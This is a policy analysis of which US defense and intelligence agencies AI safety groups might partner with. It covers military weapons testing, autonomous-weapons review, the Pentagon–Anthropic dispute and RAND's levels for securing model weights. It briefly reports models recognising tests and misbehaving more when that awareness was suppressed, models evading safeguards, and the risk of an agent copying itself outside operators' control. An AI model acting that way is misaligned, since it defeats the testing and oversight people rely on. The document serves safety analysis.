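# Choosing partners within the national security state for AI safety goals

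## The agencies and the safety goals they might serve

Organizations that want advanced AI to be safe often need something from the US government, but few have enough staff to try to work with more than one or two of its offices at a time. Many of the offices they could approach belong to the national security state, meaning the departments, agencies, laboratories and advisory centers whose main work is defense, intelligence, weapons, or protection against foreign and terrorist threats. These bodies have money, legal powers and technical staff that most civilian offices lack. They also have their own goals, and some of their leaders get credit for moving fast.

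The choice of office also tends to determine the agenda. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, decided to focus on the US Defense Department and the intelligence agencies after the House and Senate wrote more than 30 AI provisions into their drafts of the yearly defense bill. The program it announced in *Beyond Export Controls* covers deterrence, autonomous weapons, and the military's ability to hire and buy well. Those subjects are reasonable for that audience, but someone whose main worry is that a company will release a model nobody can control would find little on the list.

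### What each goal requires

The AI safety goals here are to prevent loss of control over AI systems, catastrophic misuse, theft of powerful models, and release or use of models before adequate testing. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

A research group working on loss of control might have a promising way to notice when an AI agent starts working around its operators, but lack money and computing time. A licensing office would be no help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's directive on AI in defense and intelligence, instructs agencies to prioritize research on "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor and correct a system.

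Addressing misuse requires testing by people with specialized knowledge. To find out whether a model would help a terrorist build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which facts matter, and many of those facts are secret.

Preventing the theft of model weights depends mostly on secure facilities. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal them wants guarded data centers, vetted employees and early warning. NSPM-11 offers "willing" companies threat intelligence, help vetting personnel, and joint exercises in which friendly attackers test their defenses.

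Premature release is harder to prevent, because a company can ignore a bad test result unless someone has the power to make it wait. That power usually comes from licensing. Trump ruled out a licensing requirement in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but within two weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its newest models.

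None of these powers extends to a model built in Beijing. An American rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions at best only partly achieves its purpose until other nuclear-armed states accept something similar, so its proposer also needs diplomats. The same small group could propose a plan to prevent the theft of model weights and a plan to license model releases, and the two plans might involve entirely different government offices.

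### Who holds which powers

Statutes and orders set out what an agency may do, but it is much harder to see what earns its leaders praise. Some evidence comes from the tasks the White House assigns. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed of adoption first. Officials' comments to reporters about one another provide more evidence. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted a senior official who credited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with "fixing a problem" after he imposed the controls on Anthropic. An unnamed source called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a "sober actor", while Bessent and his allies thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had shown too little urgency. These people were not neutral, but none of their judgments concerned how well anyone had tested a model.

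The last column below is therefore partly inference from each agency's tasks.

| Agency | What it is for | Answers to | Legal power over AI companies | Praise or blame for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Deterring and fighting wars | President | Contract terms, including termination | Fielding AI fast; weapons that fail |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepting foreign communications; protecting classified systems | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence | Decides which models qualify for voluntary review; cannot compel access | Good intercepts; leaks |
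| CIA and other intelligence agencies | Learning what foreign powers can and will do | Mostly the Director of National Intelligence | Almost none at home | Timely warning; missed threats |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories | Maintaining nuclear weapons | Secretary of Energy | None over models; control of nuclear secrets | A reliable stockpile; accidents and security lapses |
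| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Controlling sensitive exports | Secretary of Commerce | Export licenses and penalties, for chips and for models | Keeping technology from rivals; lost American sales |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing AI models | Secretary of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | Useful tests; slowing industry |
| DARPA and IARPA, the military and intelligence research funders | Paying for risky research | Pentagon research chief; Director of National Intelligence | None; research contracts | Breakthroughs; surprise by a rival |
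| Defense research centers, such as units of RAND and MITRE | Independent analysis and engineering | Sponsoring agencies; their own trustees | None | Advice that sponsors trust; errors |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defending civilian federal networks | Secretary of Homeland Security | None; binding orders to civilian agencies only | Quick repairs; breaches |
| Homeland security and health offices for biological threats | Detecting and preparing for outbreaks and attacks | Their two department secretaries | None; conditions on research grants | Readiness; a missed outbreak |
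| State Department | Negotiating with other governments | President | Licenses for arms exports | Agreements; concessions |

Very few of these bodies can make an AI company do anything. CAISI, whose name sounds most like a safety regulator's, has perhaps the weakest footing of all because no statute sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Officials can therefore redirect it without asking Congress. By November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

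Authority over the agencies has also shifted. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton described the job as assessing risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). So an intelligence official may now decide on a proposal that an outside group brings to, say, Commerce.

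Funding matters when choosing an agency to work with. Congress funds agencies through appropriations, usually yearly and for stated purposes, but a president can assign an agency a task without any appropriation for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 relied on existing funds. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 money to run it.

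Classification limits information to people who have a clearance and a need to know. This lets testers work with weapons knowledge that no public body could handle, but it also means an organization may help design a test and never learn how the models performed.

A partnership also depends on who within the agency agrees to it. Political appointees can commit an agency quickly but serve at the president's pleasure, while career staff do the work and usually stay when administrations change. Axios reported that by June 2026 David Sacks, one of the two architects of Trump's AI agenda, had stepped back from daily work and the other, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. Any understanding that rested on them alone became less valuable. Career posts are safer, though the difference has shrunk. In February 2025, the administration included the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, in its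 plans for mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios (2025).

### How a partnership could feed a race

A race is a contest in which rivals give up caution to be first, each because it expects the others to do so. A toy calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer has finished a model and could spend three more months testing it. Write $p$ for the chance, as the developer sees it, that a rival will not wait, and $V$ for what the developer loses by falling behind. Write $r$ for the chance of an accident that the tests would have prevented, and $L$ for the developer's own loss if the accident happens. Waiting costs $pV$ on average and not waiting costs $rL$, so the developer skips the tests when

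$$pV > rL.$$

The public would prefer the right-hand side to include the whole harm of an accident, which may be far larger than $L$. Each developer's haste also raises the other's estimate of $p$, so two fairly cautious companies can end up racing.

A security agency can affect every term except, perhaps, the rival's actual intentions. It raises $V$ by buying capability. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NSPM-11 contains an instruction to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design. It is unclear how much this raises $V$,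 because the companies have many other customers, and losing a month with the Pentagon may matter less to them than losing a month with everyone else.

When an agency gets its budget by warning about a foreign rival, its warnings give developers and presidents grounds to think that nobody else will wait. The warnings may well be true, but they still raise $p$. SecurityWeek reports that in May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of his AI order and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He took that lead as a reason for speed, and he would probably have done the same if he had believed the United States was behind.

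Hidden safety findings distort $r$. Administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks also shows others how to do it. The developer may still learn its own results, since the order allows agencies to share assessments with companies. But rival developers, customers and most of Congress are left with a wrong estimate of $r$.

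Agencies can also move the same terms the other way. An agency that can punish a reckless release raises $L$. Intelligence that a rival is further behind than feared lowers $p$, if someone is willing to report it.

### Four positions on partners

Some reformers would work with the military and the intelligence agencies, because these will adopt AI anyway and need to understand how it fails. Anne Neuberger, once the NSA's chief risk officer, argues for a "deep technical and operational partnership" of this kind in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). Others would seek out technical safety cultures, above all the nuclear laboratories, whose staff have spent decades on what they call surety, which means keeping a weapon safe from accident, secure from misuse and reliable when ordered. A third group prefers civilian, defensive and control agencies such as CAISI, CISA and BIS,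 because they think defensive missions (tasks whose success lowers harm without requiring a capability lead over a rival) give officials less reason to hurry. A fourth group would stay outside, because they fear that access is more likely to silence reformers than to make the agencies more cautious.

### Timeline, 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service and White House documents supply the dates of orders and official announcements; press reports supply most of the others.

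- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds the Biden administration's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- February 2025: Vice President Vance tells a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the future of AI.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, recalls.
- July 2025: The White House releases its AI Action Plan.
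- September 5, 2025: Trump gives the Defense Department a secondary name, the Department of War.
- December 18, 2025: Officials meet 24 technology companies about the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program for AI in science, as Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, reports.
- January 2026: The Defense Department issues a new AI strategy.
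- February 2026: The US delegation in India rejects global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
- March 2026: The White House publishes a framework for national AI legislation.
- May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
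- May 2026: The Defense Department announces classified-network agreements with eight AI companies.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces a Biden-era memorandum.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which return on July 1.
- August 2026: The White House says its framework for testing frontier models is complete and withholds the contents, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports.
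- September 2026: The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe.
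- October 4, 2026: Trump names Clayton to lead the AI task force.
- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISI staff answer informally to a White House office.
- December 3, 2026: The White House publishes the six companies' pledges to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports.

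## The Defense Department: a testing tradition under pressure to move fast

Commanders have a strong reason to care whether AI works, because soldiers die when weapons fail. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, traces decades of investment in testing to incidents like these.

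Civilian AI agencies have nothing comparable, and they also lack the Pentagon's legal duty to test major weapons under realistic conditions and report the results to Congress. The Pentagon is also a large customer. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A clause in such a contract can bind a company that no AI statute covers. If the department required evidence that a model stays under its operators' control, its suppliers would have to produce it, and they might well use the same methods on the models they sell to other customers.

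### How the military tests a weapon

Before fielding a system, the military tests it and reports the results to someone other than its builder, a practice called test and evaluation. Engineers run the first stage, developmental testing. The contractor tests components and software in the laboratory, then puts them together. The program office, the military team managing the purchase, runs prototypes on government ranges and compares the results with the specifications. Everyone expects failures at this stage, and the engineers fix what broke and test again. They also want the program to survive, which is reasonable, since their job is to make the system work.

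Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with a system. A test organization separate from the program office writes a plan. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "test office" from here on) decides whether the plan is good enough if the program is on its oversight list. Soldiers or sailors then operate production-like versions of the system in realistic conditions, often against colleagues who play an enemy. The law mostly bars the contractor's employees from taking part. The director then reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat, and a major program cannot go into full production before that report is in. The secretary may still buy a weapon that did badly, but the congressional committees that fund it will know how it did in testing.

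Congress created the test office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a lawmakers' letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. One difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 missions. A hundred realistic trials would then show nothing wrong about 90 percent of the time, since

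$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Testers would need roughly 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. They can run that many in simulation, but rarely in field exercises.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a trial as in the field. CNAS notes that on some tests for misbehavior, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of test awareness more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. Those are 2025 models, but nothing suggests that newer ones are less able to detect tests.

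This may favor the military's way of testing, because a long exercise on real equipment is probably harder for a model to recognize as a test than a set of typed scenarios. CNAS recommends building test environments that closely copy military systems and running exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards catch it. Researchers who study loss of control already know how to design such exercises, and the Pentagon has the test ranges to run them.

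### Reviews of autonomous weapons

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapons that can select and strike targets without further action by a human operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes two rounds of approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must all approve. The test office belongs to a working group on these weapons, but its approval is not required.

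The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the review is. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that reviews under the updated directive had begun, but that the details were not public.

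Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools or unarmed systems, and this gap matters for AI safety. CNAS considers misalignment most dangerous in models with strong cyber abilities, since operators may never regain control of a model that copies itself to outside computers. A military hacking agent with those abilities would not need a 3000.09 review.

The directive may also be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump used NSPM-11 to order a rewrite within 90 days that would "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would address the risks if the new version compressed testing. The deadline passed on September 3, but it is unclear whether the department has finished the rewrite. The January 2023 version seems to be the latest public one. In *The Pentagon’s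 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors a modest update, partly because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the department's AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In the memorandum, which carries the name Department of War (2026), he calls military AI a race and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

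- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it).
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.
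- Project Grant would move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain further.
- GenAI.mil puts leading commercial models in the hands of the department's three million personnel.
- Enterprise Agents produces a playbook for using AI agents in office work.

How Hegseth measures progress probably matters more than the projects themselves, though Agent Network is the obvious worry for anyone concerned about loss of control, and Ender's Foundry could help with the shortage of trials. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, ranks a wider group of AI efforts "by speed and impact". Funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release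 and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Commanders who hold an exercise without meaningful use of AI can expect a review of the exercise's budget.

None of the listed measures counts accidents, near misses, or problems that testers found. A measure of mission impact could in principle reflect failures, since a tool that does not work has little impact. The 30-day target also leaves testers little time to find problems. A tester who needs three months may be reporting on a model that the department has already replaced.

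Hegseth names test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law prescribes for major weapons. It is less clear whether it could waive the 3000.09 review, which is mostly department policy, because the directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary. The under secretary who runs the board, Emil Michael, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

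For AI safety, the memo's most striking claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth does not define alignment. CNAS notes that in the AI office's own lexicon, it is a measure of how well a model's behavior represents human preferences or values. CNAS uses a narrower definition common among researchers, that an aligned system pursues the objectives its operators intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway. The agent was still competent at moving through the course, but it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. A targeting system with that kind of flaw would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

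The sentence comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so Hegseth may even have meant agreement among offices. If he was using the lexicon's meaning, he was accepting models whose values do not quite match their users', which is tolerable in a program that drafts memos. Under the researchers' meaning, he was accepting that agents in the kill chain might pursue goals nobody gave them. The memo contains no estimate of either risk.

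CNAS calls the urgency appropriate. It argues that capability used to limit what the military could do with AI, but that trust will be the limit from now on, so the side that can rely on its systems will be able to use them more. This is likely the best argument for an AI safety group to bring to the Pentagon, because officials can accept it without giving up speed.

### Cuts to the test office

By the time Hegseth signed the strategy, he had removed most of the test office's staff. On May 27, 2025, he ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, which removed the Institute for Defense Analyses analysts who handled its test data. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth argued that the office had redundant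 and non-statutory functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year. By September 2025, the number of posts had risen to 45, Military Times reports.

From January to June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the order's effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) compared staffing data from before and after the order, and drew on internal documents and interviews with officials from the test office, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service. It did not examine any weapons. Much of its information on workload came from the test office's action officers, who each follow particular programs. These officers said they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both.

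The numbers support the remaining staff's account of the damage, though people who have just lost most of their colleagues may exaggerate. The list of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the staff shrank even faster. There were about two programs per authorized post before the cut and nearly four after the partial recovery, not counting the lost contractors. Some programs left the list simply because they had completed their tests, been canceled or been merged. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though a new cyber unit grew faster than most of the office.

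The largest gap in test oversight may be the "middle tier" of acquisition, a purchasing route that lets the services skip many of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. Congress never explicitly included middle-tier programs in the test office's mandate. It provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend oversight to more of them, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. A service in a hurry to field an AI-enabled weapon would have good reason to choose it. A commercial chatbot bought as office software probably never gets on the oversight list.

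GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with flaws that a larger test office would have caught, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. It left Congress to consider whether to require oversight of middle-tier programs. According to the lawmakers' letter from Warren's office, all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026, leaving the public with less information about its work.

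### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed its $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military and its other vendors soon built the company's Claude models deeply into their systems. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused, and the negotiations collapsed.

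In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations under two separate laws.

Two courts ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She called it "illegal and baseless" and found unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply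 sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation (Reuters, in Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

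In May, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon made agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which accepted terms allowing "lawful operational use". Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute.

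The Pentagon holds that software for defense must be available for all lawful purposes. A serious democratic argument supports this position. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do, but a company's executives answer to none of them. If a vendor could forbid a lawful operation, it would have a veto over the armed forces without having been elected.

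Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. In its request for a new hearing, it added that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The department is surely right that it need not buy a product whose conditions it dislikes. The penalty is harder to defend, because the department could have ended the contract instead. It might answer that Claude would still have reached it through other vendors' products. "Lawful" is also a loose standard here. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the department writes the main policy on them itself and is now rewriting it.

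Part of the quarrel is factual, though, and a working test system could help settle that part. Operational tests are designed to establish whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, and neither a vendor nor a defense secretary who wants to move fast is the best judge of that. The argument that government should decide would be more persuasive if Hegseth had left the government's testers enough staff.

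The episode also suggests that the Pentagon can influence AI companies a great deal when it wants to. Anthropic estimated its lost business at billions of dollars, many times the value of the contract. Here the department used its influence to remove restrictions, and other companies will have noticed what happened to one that told its customer a model was not ready.

### What Congress has done and proposed

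Some members of Congress want to use the department's purchasing power to get safety information. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. The companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

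If the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act passed, the Pentagon would learn from most of the leading American developers about warning signs of loss of control. When Vincent asked the sponsors about the bill, Banks talked about adversaries stealing technology, while Gillibrand talked about guardrails. A safety measure may have a better chance if it also serves counterintelligence.

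New law is more likely to come through the yearly defense bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a 2027 version that would write the 3000.09 review process into statute, putting it beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under the draft, operators of autonomous weapons would need a way to intervene or shut them down, and the department would keep records of how systems select targets and a repository of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which came largely from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

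Its prospects are uncertain. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate draft would also require the test office to check that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

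In the 2026 defense act, Congress told the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also required the secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job, which is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds cut. Hegseth keeps moving quickly. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported near-term deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months before.

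### Offices with a reason to want bad news

The test office is still the obvious place to start. Its duties are set by statute, its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, and its reputation depends on finding problems before soldiers do. But its staff may not have time to use a research group's method for testing AI agents, even if the method is good and they all like it. The services' own operational test organizations are larger and have much the same professional interest, but they answer to service chiefs who usually want the weapon being tested.

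The department's lawyers and its under secretary for policy would share the blame if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. The under secretary also takes part in both stages of review under Directive 3000.09, at least until a new version of the directive appears. Combat units would suffer most from unreliable AI, but their commanders now have to show that they use it. Of two officials who asked for anonymity, one told reporters at a conference in September that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey", and the other had banned staff from bringing in any product that they had not run through AI at least once.

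Michael's research office and the Chief Digital and AI Office know the most about the technology, and Hegseth judges them on speed. They are unlikely to welcome a finding that the department should wait, but they might welcome one that helps them choose which model to buy. Now that the department has several suppliers, its buyers can use evidence of problems with any one model, though they have much less use for evidence of problems with all of them.

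## Intelligence agencies and the protection of AI models from theft

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. A developer can fix a model that it runs itself, cut off a customer who abuses it, or withdraw it for a while, as Anthropic had to in June, but it can do none of this to a copy in someone else's data center. The thief also avoids nearly all the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) of output.

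AI companies probably cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights without help. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and many have little to do with software. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an engineer, get its own candidate hired, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the company. The company can't tell that candidate from any other qualified applicant, and only an agency that watches the foreign service is likely to find out who sent him. This is the best argument for working with American intelligence agencies to prevent theft.

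### Which agency does what

Some NSA staff intercept foreign communications and break into foreign networks, while others protect classified systems and help defense contractors secure theirs. The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, belongs to the protective side and advises companies on threats to AI systems. President Trump's June order also put the NSA in charge of classified tests of new models' hacking abilities, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

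The FBI investigates spying inside the United States, so a company that suspects an employee would normally call the FBI first. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google did not question him until December 2023.

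The CIA recruits sources abroad who might reveal which AI companies a foreign service has chosen as targets, but it has no police powers and would have to pass the lead to the FBI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies' work and sets priorities for catching foreign spies. The office has shrunk since August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut it by more than 40 percent and fold its cyber threat center into other units. Her successor, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House task force on AI, so he can raise the theft of AI models with the president directly.

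### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and described the security that would probably stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access controls |
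| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those serving users; eight independent layers |

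Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in the priority the attacker gives the operation. A leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but only a handful of the kind that level 5 should stop. The weights of the best American model would presumably justify one of these.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that companies would likely need help from the national security community to do so. Its experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but agreed less about each higher level. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about attacks that almost nobody can discuss in public.

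Work has begun on security level 5, which Sella Nevo and his RAND colleagues defined. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is written for AI data centers that have to stay productive.

### What the companies have reached

Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a December 4 Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection to the method is fair, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports much the same conclusion. The company wrote that state attackers using previously unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier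 developer could stop them.

Anthropic has meanwhile recommended RAND's level 4 to the industry as a whole, according to the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Attackers do not always need to be very sophisticated. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They had access to it for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

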